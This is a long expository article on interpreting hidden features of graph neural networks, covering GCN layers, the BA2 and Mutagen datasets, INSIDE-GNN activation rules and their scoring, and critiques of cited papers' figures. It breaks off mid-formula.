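# Describing the hidden features of neural networks in human terms, and checking the descriptions against the model

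## Graph neural networks and their hidden features

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The last list is the answer, and the layers between the input and the answer are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers match known examples. After training, some numbers in the hidden layers respond to particular properties of the input, called hidden features, such as a stripe in a photograph or a group of atoms in a molecule. Finding where a network holds a feature is largely routine, since anyone who has the weights can print every number. Describing the feature in ordinary terms is harder, because nobody chose it and people may not have a word for it. Part of the field of interpretability tries to supply such descriptions and check them.

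Graphs are convenient for studying how to describe hidden features because many graph structures already have names. A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule or the papers and citations in a literature. A node's degree is the number of neighbours it has. Three nodes that all neighbour one another form a triangle, and any part of a graph is a subgraph. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph and computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with its neighbours' vectors. Researchers hope that words like "degree" and "triangle", or the name of a chemical group, will be enough to describe what those vectors respond to.

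### From a graph to a class

The design that matters most here is the graph convolutional network (GCN). Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced it to sort the papers in citation networks by topic. Every node starts with a vector. For an atom this is usually a one-hot code, with one entry per chemical element, 1 for the atom's own element and 0 everywhere else. Each layer then gives every node a new vector:

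$$h_v^{\ell} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_\ell \sum_{w \in N(v)} \frac{e_{w,v}}{\sqrt{d_v d_w}}\; h_w^{\ell-1}\Big)$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $h_v^{\ell}$ is the embedding of node $v$ at layer $\ell$. Each of its $K$ entries is a component, or neuron. $h_v^0$ is the starting vector.
- $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, with $v$ itself added.
- $e_{w,v}$ is the weight of the edge between $w$ and $v$. In an unweighted graph it is 1, also for the link from a node to itself.
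- $d_v$ is the sum of the weights of $v$'s edges, self-link included. In an unweighted graph that is the degree plus one.
- $W_\ell$ is a matrix of numbers that training sets. All nodes share it.
- ReLU replaces every negative number with 0 and leaves the rest alone. A component is active at a node when its value there is above zero.

The square root keeps nodes with many neighbours from swamping the sum.

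*On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024) has a misprint in its formula for the GCN layer. The node's own vector $h_v^{\ell-1}$ appears inside the sum, where the neighbour's vector $h_w^{\ell-1}$ belongs. The group's conference paper, *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, has the same misprint. Taken literally, the formula would only rescale the node's own vector and never mix in a neighbour's. Kipf and Welling's appendix gives the correct form, as does *torch_geometric.nn.conv.GCNConv*, the GCN layer's documentation in the GNN software library PyTorch Geometric.

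Much of a graph neural network's accuracy comes from each node's neighbours. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, Kipf and Welling's network classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly. A version that used only each paper's own words, without the citations, classified 55.1% correctly.

### One layer by hand

In a small example graph, a nitrogen atom has edges to two oxygens and a carbon, and there are no other edges. These four atoms form a nitro group and the carbon it is attached to. The count $d$ includes an atom's neighbours and the atom itself, so the nitrogen has $d = 4$ and each of the other atoms has $d = 2$. The entries of each starting vector stand for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, in that order, so the carbon starts as $(1,0,0)$, the nitrogen as $(0,1,0)$ and each oxygen as $(0,0,1)$.

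The sum multiplies a node's own vector by $1/d$, which is 0.25 for the nitrogen and 0.5 for each of the other atoms. It multiplies each neighbor's vector by $1/\sqrt{4 \times 2} \approx 0.354$, since every bond has the same weight. Suppose the layer has two components and the rows of $W_1$ are $(0,-2,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$, which are weights invented for this example.

| Node | Weighted sum (carbon, nitrogen, oxygen) | Component 1 | Component 2 |
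|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | (0.354, 0.25, 0.707) | 0.21 | 0 |
| Carbon | (0.5, 0.354, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each oxygen | (0, 0.354, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

At the nitrogen, component 1 is $-2 \times 0.25 + 0.707 \approx 0.21$. At an oxygen, the same row gives $-2 \times 0.354 + 0.5 \approx -0.21$, which ReLU turns into 0. So component 1 is active only at the nitrogen in this graph.

After this one layer, the carbon's embedding contains no information from the oxygens, which are two steps away. A second layer would mix in the nitrogen's new embedding, which already includes information from the oxygens. Each layer extends the reach by one edge, so a node's embedding at layer $\ell$ depends on its ego-graph of radius $\ell$, which is the node and everything within $\ell$ steps of it.

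This is very slightly wrong. The starting vectors come only from inside the ego-graph, but the weights depend on node degrees, and the degree of a node on the rim includes its edges to nodes outside. If the carbon gained two more bonds, its $d$ would rise from 2 to 4 and its weight in the nitrogen's sum would fall from 0.354 to 0.25, even though the new atoms are two steps from the nitrogen.

To classify a whole graph, the network must reduce many node vectors to one. The last layer of the GNN in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives each node two components, one for each class. The network sums each component over all nodes and applies softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each total and divides by the sum of the results, so that the outputs can serve as probabilities. If the toy layer above were the last one, its totals would be 0.21 and 0.5, and the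 probabilities would be 0.43 and 0.57.

Real networks of this kind are small by current standards but still far too large to follow by eye. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues train GCNs with three layers and $K = 20$, so a molecule of 30 atoms produces 1,800 hidden numbers.

### Two datasets: BA2 and Mutagen

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced BA-2motifs, or BA2, a dataset for testing explanation methods against a known answer. It has 1,000 graphs of 25 nodes each. Most of each graph is a random Barabási–Albert graph, which is built by adding nodes one at a time, with each new node more likely to connect to nodes that already have many connections. Half of the graphs have a five-node cycle attached, and the other half have a "house" attached. The network has to classify each graph by which of these two patterns it contains.

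PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.datasets.motif_generator.house* defines the house as five nodes and six edges. Two floor nodes are joined to each other, and each is joined to the corner node above it. The two corners and the single roof node above them are all joined to one another, forming a triangle. The floor nodes and the roof node therefore have degree 2 and the corner nodes degree 3, plus one for whichever node is linked to the random graph. The floor nodes are not in a triangle, but each neighbours a corner that is.

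Deleting the edge between the corners leaves a five-node cycle, so the two classes of BA2 differ by a single edge. That edge creates the triangle, a four-node square and a pair of adjacent degree-3 nodes. It also adds one to the total number of edges. A connected graph of 25 nodes needs at least 24 edges. A cycle raises that minimum to 25 and a house raises it to 26, for a mean of 25.5. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) lists an average of 25.48, which leaves practically no room for loops in the random part. (Some papers list about 51 because they count every edge in both directions.) A network could separate the classes through any of these differences. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues, whose GCN reaches 97% on BA2's test graphs, acknowledge that a model sometimes picks up an explanation other than the intended one that discriminates just as well.

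A GCN that starts every node from the same vector cannot detect triangles as such. It has to rely on neighbour counts that go along with them. For example, in a graph made up of a triangle and a separate five-node cycle, every node has two neighbours and $d = 3$, so its weighted sum is a third of its own vector plus a third of each neighbour's. If all eight nodes start from the same vector, this sum equals that vector, and they all get the same embedding at this layer and every later one. A description of a BA2 feature in terms of triangles may therefore pick out exactly the right nodes even though the network is responding to something else that accompanies triangles in this dataset.

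The formula above leaves out the bias, a trained constant that can be added to each component before ReLU. BA2's nodes have no labels, and *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* starts each of them from the value 1. Without a bias, these identical starting vectors would make every node's vector a positive multiple of the same vector, so a component would be active at all nodes or at none. But Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues find components that are active at some BA2 nodes and silent at others, so their network presumably has a bias. PyTorch Geometric's GCN layer includes one by default.

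The Mutagen dataset contains 4,337 real molecules, each labeled by whether it is mutagenic (able to cause mutations in DNA). The standard laboratory screen for mutagenicity is the Ames test. *SAR Modeling to Predict Ames Mutagenicity Across Different Salmonella typhimurium Strains* explains that the test uses bacteria that have lost the ability to make the amino acid histidine. If a chemical restores that ability, it has caused a mutation. Mutagenic compounds make poor drugs, so drug developers want to identify them early.

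Mutagen is useful for testing descriptions because chemists had already identified many of the substructures associated with mutagenicity. Kazius (2008), in *Computers and drug discovery*, assembled a large mutagenicity dataset to look for toxicophores, chemical substructures that go with toxicity. Eight general toxicophores were enough to detect most of the mutagens, and Kazius refined them into twenty-nine specific ones. Luo and colleagues, who call the dataset MUTAG, use NO₂ (the nitro group in the example above) and NH₂, each on a carbon ring, as the expected answer. The rings alone do not distinguish the two classes, because they are common in both.

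A GNN trained on these molecules need not have rediscovered the chemists' list. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' network is right on 78.6% of the test molecules, so whatever it responds to, it misjudges about one in five. (Their class names invite mistakes, too. The 2,401 mutagens are the "negative" class in their tables, while the house is "positive" in BA2, where Luo and colleagues gave it the label 0.)

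### Locating, reading and confirming

People who talk about "finding" a feature in a network can mean quite different things.

A description can locate a feature exactly, by giving its layer, its components and the value they must exceed, without telling a person what the feature represents. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues locate features with activation rules, which are sets of components that tend to be active together in graphs given the same class. They acknowledge in *What Does My GNN Really Capture?* that people cannot easily interpret these rules.

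Reading a feature means describing it in terms a person understands. An obvious description of component 1 of the toy layer is "a nitrogen with two oxygen neighbours". This description is correct for all four atoms and matches a known toxicophore.

The reading fails when checked against the network. If the same layer is run on a carbon joined to one oxygen and nothing else, both atoms have $d = 2$, both weighted sums are $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$, and component 1 is 0.5 at both. It is active at two atoms with no nitrogen anywhere, and more strongly than it was in the nitro group. Component 1 responds when oxygen outweighs nitrogen by more than two to one in the weighted sum. This is visible in the row $(0,-2,1)$ because the layer has only six weights. The later layers have 400 weights each, too many to interpret by inspection, so the practical way to find out what their components respond to is to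 run the network on inputs chosen for the purpose.

A description of a hidden feature can fit hundreds of graphs and make chemical sense but still be wrong, because hidden layers rather easily reflect structure that people can recognise. Kipf and Welling ran a three-layer GCN with random weights on a well-known graph of the ties among 34 members of a karate club. The node vectors were comparable to those of DeepWalk, a method that needs training to produce them. So even an untrained network can evidently have components that correspond to something a person would recognise.

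A scientist who hopes to learn chemistry from an accurate network needs the description of its features to be true of the network. Otherwise, the next experiment tests a pattern that the network never learned. An auditor also needs a true description because these networks may be used in drug discovery and diagnosis, where a plausible but false one creates what Luo and colleagues call "undue trust" in how the network will handle cases outside the dataset.

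## Activation rules: groups of neurons that fire together

A network can spread one feature over several components, so each activation rule is a set of components. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues find these rules with a method called INSIDE-GNN.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues want a short list of rules that still accounts for the network's answers on the whole dataset, and they stop at ten rules per layer and class. Listing every set of neurons that is often active would not help much. They point to earlier rule mining in deep belief networks, an older kind of neural network, which produced so many patterns that the results were mostly unusable.

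### Activations, rules and support

The first step is to run the trained network on every graph in the dataset and record which components are active at which nodes. The activation matrix for each layer has a row for every node of every graph and a column for every component. An entry is 1 if the component is active at that node, and 0 otherwise. For Mutagen, one layer's matrix has about 131,000 rows and 20 columns. The search for rules uses only these matrices and the network's predictions for the same graphs.

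A rule pairs a set of components from one layer with one of the two classes. A node satisfies the rule if every component in the set is active at that node, whether or not other components are active. The rule's support is the set of graphs that contain at least one such node and that the network assigns to the rule's class.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues illustrate this with four small graphs and a layer of six components. The network puts the first two graphs in class 1, and their nodes have these active components:

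| Node | Graph 1 | Graph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 6 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 6 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 2, 6 | 3, 5 |
| 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 5, 6 |

For example, nodes 1 and 3 of the first graph and node 2 of the second satisfy the rule {1, 6} → class 1, so its support is these two graphs. Component 1 is inactive at every node of the other two graphs, which the network assigns to class 0.

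(Some of the group's other papers, such as Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2022), in *In pursuit of the hidden features of GNN's internal representations*, print a stricter definition, in which the components outside the set must be inactive. That can't be what they intend. No node in the toy example has exactly components 1 and 6 active, so the rule would have no support at all.)

### Scoring a rule

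A layer of 20 components has 1,048,575 possible sets, so INSIDE-GNN needs a way to rank them. Frequency alone is a poor guide, because a component that is active nearly everywhere will be active alongside almost any other. De Bie (2010), in *Maximum entropy models and subjective interestingness*, makes the same point about transaction databases, where frequent items will often occur together even if they are unrelated. How interesting a set is depends on what the analyst already knows.

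INSIDE-GNN treats two kinds of totals as known, namely how many components are active at each node and at how many nodes each component is active. It then assigns every entry of the matrix a probability of being 1, such that the expected totals match the real ones. These probabilities are the background model. Many different sets of probabilities would fit, and INSIDE-GNN chooses the one with maximum entropy, which is the least committed. De Bie's reasoning is that any other choice amounts to slipping in extra assumptions. For a matrix of ones and zeros the solution has a simple form:

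$$P(H[v,k]=1) = \frac{e^{\lambda_v+\mu_k}}{1+e^{\lambda_v+\mu_k}}$$

Here $H[v,k]$ is the entry for node $v$ and component $k$, $\lambda_v$ is a number fitted to the node, and $\mu_k$ is a number fitted to the component. De Bie proves that maximising entropy makes the entries independent of one another. Nodes with the same number of active components share the same $\lambda$, so a layer of 20 components needs at most 21 values of $\lambda$ and 20 of $\mu$, however many nodes there are.

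The information content of a rule measures how surprising its activations are under this model:

$$IC(A \to c) = \sum_{G \in \mathrm{Supp}} \; \max_{v} \; \sum_{k \in A} -\log_2 P(H[v,k]=1)$$

For each supporting graph, INSIDE-GNN takes the node whose match to the rule is most surprising and adds up the surprise of its components. A component with probability 0.5 contributes one bit, and one with probability 0.99 contributes about 0.01 bits. In their toy example, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use probabilities of 0.72 and 0.34 for the first graph and 0.99 and 0.47 for the second, which gives a total of 0.47 + 1.56 + 0.01 + 1.09 = 3.13 bits across the two graphs.

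Long rules are harder to take in, so INSIDE-GNN divides a rule's information content by its description length, which is 1 plus 0.6 for each component. De Bie had suggested this kind of ratio as a measure of how much information a description compresses. The toy rule has two components, so its length is 2.2 and its score is 3.13 / 2.2 = 1.42. A third component would raise the score only if it added more than 0.6 × 1.42 ≈ 0.85 bits, and lengthening a rule can reduce the number of graphs that support it but never increase it.

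The constant 1 affects the ranking of the rules, although Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues write that it does not. For example, with the constant, a two-component rule worth 5 bits scores 2.27 and a one-component rule worth 3 bits scores 1.88. Without it, the shorter rule ranks first, with a score of 5 to 4.17. The constant reduces the penalty on length, so it partly affects how long the top-ranked rules are.

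The paper's toy example also contains an error, though it doesn't affect the method. The columns of the probability table are ordered from the most active component to the least active, but the worked calculation uses them as if they were components 1 to 6. With the right columns, the four probabilities are 0.346, 0.556, 0.474 and 0.762, the information content is 3.85 and the score is 1.75.

So far, the score is high for any surprising set of components that many graphs share. To find sets that go with one class, INSIDE-GNN computes the score separately on the graphs that the network puts in each class and subtracts one from the other. If the classes are unequal in size, it first multiplies the smaller class's score by the ratio of the larger class's size to the smaller's. With 400 graphs in one class and 1,600 in the other, that ratio is 4. In the toy example, both classes have two graphs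 and nothing in class 0 satisfies the rule, so the difference is 1.42.

After choosing the best rule, INSIDE-GNN adds it to what is already known. It sets the probability to 1 for every component of the rule at every node that satisfies it. Since the logarithm of 1 is 0, the same rule now scores nothing, and rules that overlap with it score less. In the toy example the set {1, 2, 6} occurs only in the first graph and at first scores 1.20, with the right columns. Once {1, 6} is on the list, only component 2 is still news, and the score falls to 0.35. INSIDE-GNN then looks for the next best rule, and stops when it has ten for that layer and class or when the best remaining score is below 10. (Scores on real datasets are much higher than in the toy example, because the information content adds up over hundreds or thousands of graphs.)

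### Searching a million sets

INSIDE-GNN uses branch and bound to find the exact best rule. It arranges the possible sets of components in a tree, where each split has one branch that includes the next component and one that excludes it, and skips every branch that cannot contain a better rule than the best one found so far.

To decide which branches to skip, the search computes an upper limit on the score of any set that extends the current one. The limit combines assumptions that cannot all hold at once. For the rule's own class, it assumes that all the remaining components join the set, no supporting graph drops out, and the description gets no longer. For the other class, it counts only the current components, only the graphs that would satisfy even the largest possible set, and the greatest possible length. If the limit is below the best score so far, the search can skip the branch.

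A second test avoids duplicate rules. If every graph in the rule's class that supports the set would still support it with another component added, INSIDE-GNN adds that component immediately. If it has already excluded that component on this branch, the search backtracks, because another branch covers the same rule.

Even so, the search is slow, taking between three minutes and almost two and a half days across six datasets. It took longest on DD, whose graphs represent proteins and have 268 nodes on average. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues concede that these times show the method is feasible but don't show that it is practical.

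In 2022, Kamal, Vincent and colleagues tried two searches that no longer guarantee finding the best rule, in *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations*. Beam search builds rules one component at a time, up to nine components, and keeps only the 20 best candidates at each length. Monte Carlo tree search completes partial rules at random, scores the results, and returns more often to the partial rules that led to good scores. It repeats this up to 100,000 times for each rule.

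Beam search took under twenty minutes in every experiment, on BA2, Mutagen and two other sets of molecules. Monte Carlo tree search took about 35 hours on Mutagen, against 69 for the exhaustive search, but was slower than the exhaustive search on one of the other datasets. However, the exhaustive search times that Kamal and colleagues report are far longer than those Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues give for what should be the same job. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' search took under 12 hours on Mutagen, and three minutes on BA2 against Kamal and colleagues' two hours and 22 minutes. Both papers describe the same processor, network size and limits on the number of rules, and Kamal and colleagues do not explain the gap. Compared with Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' times, Monte Carlo tree search saves no time on any of the four datasets, while beam search is clearly faster on the three sets of molecules.

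The exhaustive search found the rules with the highest total score on the three sets of molecules, but not on BA2. There, its first two rules for one class in the last layer scored 700 and 261, while Monte Carlo tree search found two that scored 674 and 433. Picking the best available rule each time does not guarantee the best list, because every rule changes the background model for the next one.

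### How much of the network the rules cover

A list of at most 60 rules could miss most of what the network does. To check this, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe each graph only by how many of its nodes satisfy each rule. They train a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those counts, to predict the network's answer. They then measure how often the tree agrees with the network on graphs held back from training.

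| Dataset | Rules | Search time | Tree agrees with network | Share of larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 20 | 3 min | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| AIDS | 60 | 1 h 26 min | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| BBBP | 60 | 1 h 40 min | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Proteins | 29 | 2 h 17 min | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Mutagen | 60 | 11 h 39 min | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| DD | 47 | 59 h | 0.86 | 0.58 |

AIDS and BBBP are sets of molecules, labelled by activity against HIV and by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain.

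The last column, which is not in the paper, shows roughly how often a tree that always gave the same answer would agree with the network. The match is only approximate because the shares are of the true labels and the network makes some mistakes. The 0.96 on AIDS is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the 0.89 on BBBP is only 13 points better than a constant answer. The figures for Mutagen and DD are lower but more informative, because the tree beats a constant answer by about 30 points there.

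Some rules occur in nearly as many graphs of one class as of the other. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that such a rule can still separate the classes well by how many nodes satisfy it.

They conclude that the rules capture the network's inner workings well. The test supports a slightly weaker claim, that the rules preserve most of the information that decides the class. The network computes its answer from the last layer's embeddings, so almost any reasonable summary of which components are active there should predict the answer fairly well. A natural control would be to train the same tree on counts for single components or for randomly chosen sets. The paper doesn't include one, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from using these particular sets.

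### What the matrix of ones and zeros leaves out

Zero is a sensible threshold, because a component with the value 0 adds nothing to the sums in the next layer. But the activation matrix records every value above zero as 1, and the size of those values matters. In the hand-worked layer of the previous section, component 1 had the value 0.21 at the nitrogen of a nitro group and 0.5 at two atoms with no nitrogen near them. The next layer can respond differently to these two values, but a rule based on the matrix can't distinguish them.

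Other researchers have replaced zero with thresholds learned from data. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), a method for deep networks in general, gives each neuron the threshold that best separates one class from the rest, and keeps the neurons that separate it most cleanly. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a similar method for graph networks in *LogicXGNN*. They average the last layer's embeddings over each graph and train a decision tree on the averages, which selects a few useful components and a threshold for each. They then apply these thresholds to each node, producing a pattern of ones and zeros in which the zeros mark components below their thresholds.

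INSIDE-GNN's rules cannot require a component to be inactive. That could be a loss, since the absence of one thing sometimes makes another matter. Kamal and colleagues let both of their heuristic searches include inactive components. On BA2, the resulting rules had a higher total score than those from the exhaustive search, and on AIDS they beat the other heuristic rules but not the exhaustive ones. The remaining datasets showed no improvement, and Monte Carlo tree search became too slow to finish on Mutagen. The larger search still includes every rule made only of active components, so a perfect search could always start with a rule at least as good. The disappointing results are probably due more to the searches than to any lack of value in inactive components, though Kamal and colleagues leave that question open.

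INSIDE-GNN also treats each layer's matrix separately, with a new background model, so it can count a feature as new in layer 3 even if it already found that feature in layer 2. Since each node's new embedding includes its previous one, a feature that appears early can easily persist, and the 60 rules may contain the same feature two or three times. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest treating the rules of earlier layers as background knowledge for later ones. Still, first-layer rules tend to hold at more nodes of a graph than later rules do, and scores rise with depth. On four of the six datasets, some rules separate the classes very well, and these come from the last layer.

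### ActiMine-GNN

*ActiMine-GNN*, which Raj and Mileo presented at a workshop in October 2025, replaces INSIDE-GNN's slow search with FP-growth, a standard algorithm that avoids testing every combination when looking for items that often occur together. FP-growth collects sets of components that are active together at some minimum share of all nodes, typically a few per cent. Raj and Mileo keep up to 100 sets per layer, ranked by how reliably they go with one class, and train a decision tree that makes at most four checks on how common each set is in a graph. They call each path through the tree a rule, so their rules combine several sets, whereas each rule in INSIDE-GNN is a single set. For example, one rule for BA2 is that a graph contains a cycle if at least one node has pattern 13 and at least one has pattern 27.

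They obtain 8 to 15 rules per layer. To evaluate them, they delete everything except the nodes that a rule picks out and check whether the network still gives its original answer. Layer 2's rules keep 15 to 18% of the nodes, and the network's answer stays the same for 94% of graphs on BA2, 91% on AIDS and 88% on BBBP. On BA2, the rules keep four or five nodes out of 25, about the size of a house or a cycle.

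Raj and Mileo call this measure "fidelity". Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use the same word for the opposite procedure, removing the nodes and counting changed answers, so the two papers' scores are not comparable. Raj and Mileo's averages cover only graphs where a rule applies, and for each graph they use whichever way of turning the rule into a subgraph scores best. They define "infidelity" as 1 minus fidelity, so it adds no information and cannot support their claim that a low value is evidence that removing the chosen nodes would reduce the network's confidence.

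ActiMine-GNN allows a different threshold for each component, with zero as a special case. Comparing thresholds could have shown how much using zero matters, but the paper reports no results from the threshold robustness study promised in its abstract.

### Coordinates without meaning

The rule that best identifies houses in BA2 is $\{a_3, a_6, a_7, a_9, a_{10}, a_{15}\}$. It holds in 474 of the graphs the network classifies as houses and in only 16 of those it classifies as cycles. The rule shows very well which neurons fire together for houses, but not whether they respond to a roof, a triangle, a pair of neighbouring nodes with three edges each, or something nobody has thought of.

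The numbers 3, 6 and 7 are arbitrary, so studying them would not help. If someone swapped rows 3 and 4 of the layer's weight matrix, along with the matching biases and the matching columns of the next layer's matrix, the network would give exactly the same answer to every graph, but the rule would contain $a_4$ instead of $a_3$. A network trained again from a different random start would number its features differently, and quite possibly divide them among the components differently too.

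The best rule for cycles is a set of ten components, and none of them are in the house rule. This at least suggests that the network handles the two patterns in separate parts of the layer. (The paper gives this rule a support of 137 graphs in each class, which is presumably a misprint, since it also calls the rule one of the two most discriminating.)

The decision tree has the same problem. A path through it might read "more than three nodes satisfy rule 17, and none satisfy rule 42", which a reader can follow without knowing what either rule means. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge that the tree is not yet an interpretable model. Raj and Mileo describe their tree paths as human-readable, but the patterns in them are still lists of coordinates.

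Rules that score well on such units can still be poor in their readable form. Geng and colleagues give an example from GraphTrail, another method that extracts logical rules from graph networks. On the Mutagenicity dataset, GraphTrail's rules matched the network 66% of the time when Geng and colleagues scored them using its abstract internal concepts. GraphTrail also supplies a subgraph to show people what each concept means, but none of those subgraphs was chemically valid or occurred anywhere in the dataset.

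Geng and colleagues try to avoid this by building something readable into the rule from the start. Each of their basic conditions pairs a pattern of thresholded components with the exact shape of the neighbourhood around the node. In their small worked example, the final rule reduces to whether the graph has a node of degree 2. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) tested their method, LogicXGNN, on a synthetic dataset whose classes follow a known logic, and found that the rules were long and partly conflicted with that logic.

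Two of INSIDE-GNN's creators have since tried building the rules into the network itself. *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet, 2025) presents LogiX-GIN, a graph network designed to explain its decisions in logical rules. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce such rules for BBBP. Extracting them from a deeper version of the network took more than ten hours on a high-end graphics card, so the researchers used a two-layer network instead. They then had to match the rules' node numbers to atoms and discard trivial results by hand. The remaining results included rings of six carbons and chains of one nitrogen and two carbons.

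## Describing a feature by node properties such as degree and triangles

The house rule is a list of six component numbers, but a person can look at where the nodes that satisfy it are in a graph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues therefore describe those nodes. They make a table with a row for each node and columns for properties that already have names, then search for conditions on those columns that pick out the nodes satisfying the rule.

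Two of the properties are the node's degree and the number of triangles it belongs to. Another is the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of the node's neighbours that are also neighbours of each other. For a node with $k$ neighbours and $T$ triangles it is $2T/(k(k-1))$. The last is betweenness centrality, which measures how often the node lies on the way between two others. *Exploring the Semantic Content of Unsupervised Graph Embeddings* (2018) gives it as

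$$\sum_{a \neq v \neq b} \frac{\sigma_{ab}(v)}{\sigma_{ab}}$$

where $\sigma_{ab}$ is the number of shortest paths between nodes $a$ and $b$, and $\sigma_{ab}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. NetworkX, the software library that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use, divides this total by the number of pairs, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

Eight more columns hold the sum and the mean of each property over the node's neighbourhood. (Judging by the published values, the sum includes the node itself but the mean divides it by the number of neighbours alone, so a node of degree 2 with a degree sum of 7 has a "mean" of 3.5.)

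The rows below are for BA2, where a single edge links the house or cycle to a random part of 20 nodes. In this example, that edge connects to the house's roof node.

| Node | Degree | Triangles | Clustering | Betweenness | Sum of degrees | Sum of triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, floor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 7 | 1 |
| House, corner | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.078 | 11 | 3 |
| Cycle, next to the link node | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.076 | 7 | 0 |
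| Cycle, two steps from the link node | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 6 | 0 |

One further column records whether the node satisfies the rule.

### Scoring a description

Subgroup discovery is a family of methods for finding conditions under which some label is unusually common. Here the label is "satisfies the rule", and each condition is an interval for one column, such as a degree sum from 7 up to 8. A description joins one or more conditions with "and". Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues leave the search to an existing library, pysubgroup, and rank the descriptions by weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc):

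$$\mathrm{WRAcc} = s\left(\frac{t}{s} - p\right) = t - sp$$

Here $p$ is the share of nodes in the table that support the rule, $s$ is the share that fit the description, and $t$ is the share that do both. The bracket measures how much more common supporting nodes are among those that fit the description than in the whole table. Multiplying by $s$ keeps the scores of tiny groups low. A description that fits every node scores 0, because then $s = 1$ and $t = p$.

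A little algebra makes the score easier to read. Let $H$ be the share of supporting nodes that fit the description (the hit rate) and $F$ the share of other nodes that fit it (the false-alarm rate). Then $t = pH$ and $s = pH + (1-p)F$, and substituting these gives

$$\mathrm{WRAcc} = p(1-p)(H - F)$$

A perfect description has $H = 1$ and $F = 0$, so the highest possible score is $p(1-p)$. This reaches 0.25 only when exactly half of the nodes support the rule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues quote 0.25 as the maximum without this qualification. (They also give $-1$ as the bottom of the range, but the score can't go below $-0.25$.)

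Scores for rules with different values of $p$ are therefore not comparable. For example, the description of the best cycle rule in BA2 scores 0.114, which is a practically perfect fit if 13% of the nodes in its table support the rule, but corresponds to an $H - F$ of only 0.46 if half of them do. Dividing each score by its $p(1-p)$ would make them comparable, but the paper reports neither the divided scores nor $p$.

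### The floor of the house

For the house rule, the search returns four conditions, with a score of 0.240: degree 2, clustering coefficient 0, no triangles, and a triangle sum of 1. These conditions describe a floor node of the house, which has two neighbours that are not connected to each other, one of which is in a triangle.

Two of the four conditions are unnecessary. If a node of degree 2 were in a triangle, both of its neighbours would be in that triangle too, and the triangle sum would be at least 2. So "degree 2 and a triangle sum of 1" matches exactly the same nodes. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also list this shorter description, with a score of 0.238. Since both descriptions match the same nodes, their scores must differ because of the rules they describe, not the extra conditions.

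The score of 0.240 can't come from a table of all the nodes in BA2. The rule holds in 490 graphs. Even if it holds at both floor nodes in each graph, that is 980 of 25,000 nodes. The share of nodes where it holds, $p$, would then be about 0.04, and a perfect description would score 0.038. A score of 0.24 requires $p$ to be between 0.4 and 0.6. Presumably Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compared the supporting nodes with a similar number of other nodes, although they don't mention this in their account of the method.

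Descriptions of different quality can get the same score. With $p$ at one half, a score of 0.24 means that $H - F = 0.96$. The description might miss 4% of the supporting nodes and fit no others, which would be excellent. Or it might fit all of the supporting nodes and 4% of the others. In the whole dataset, 4% of the others is about 960 nodes, so nearly half of the nodes that fit the description would not satisfy the rule.

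A description can also score highly while having little to do with the class. One second-layer rule for the house class is described as "degree 2, with no triangles or clustering anywhere in the neighbourhood", which scores 0.207. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't specific to the house. It can't fit any node of a house, because every node there is either in the triangle or next to a node that is. But it does fit four of the five nodes in every cycle, the pattern that defines the other class.

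The best-scoring description on the list, "degree 3", has a similar problem. It describes a second-layer rule associated with cycles and has a WRAcc of 0.2475. But a cycle has only one node of degree 3, the one that carries the link, while a house has either one or three. WRAcc measures how well a description matches the nodes where a set of components is active, regardless of the graph's class. A description can therefore match a rule almost perfectly and still be useless for explaining how the network tells the classes apart.

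### Describing single neurons

*Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) describes one neuron at a time instead of using the activation rules. Most of the networks it studies are graph isomorphism networks (GINs), which add up the neighbours' vectors without dividing by anything. The descriptions can use "or" and "not" as well as "and". For MUTAG, a small set of mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, the basic properties include "is a nitrogen", "is next to two oxygens" and "has a neighbour of degree 3". A beam search that keeps ten candidates at each step joins these into longer formulas.

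To score a description, let $A$ be the set of nodes in a graph that fit it, and $B$ the set where the neuron's value is above a threshold. The overlap score is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \times \frac{\text{activation on nodes in both sets}}{\text{activation on all nodes}}$$

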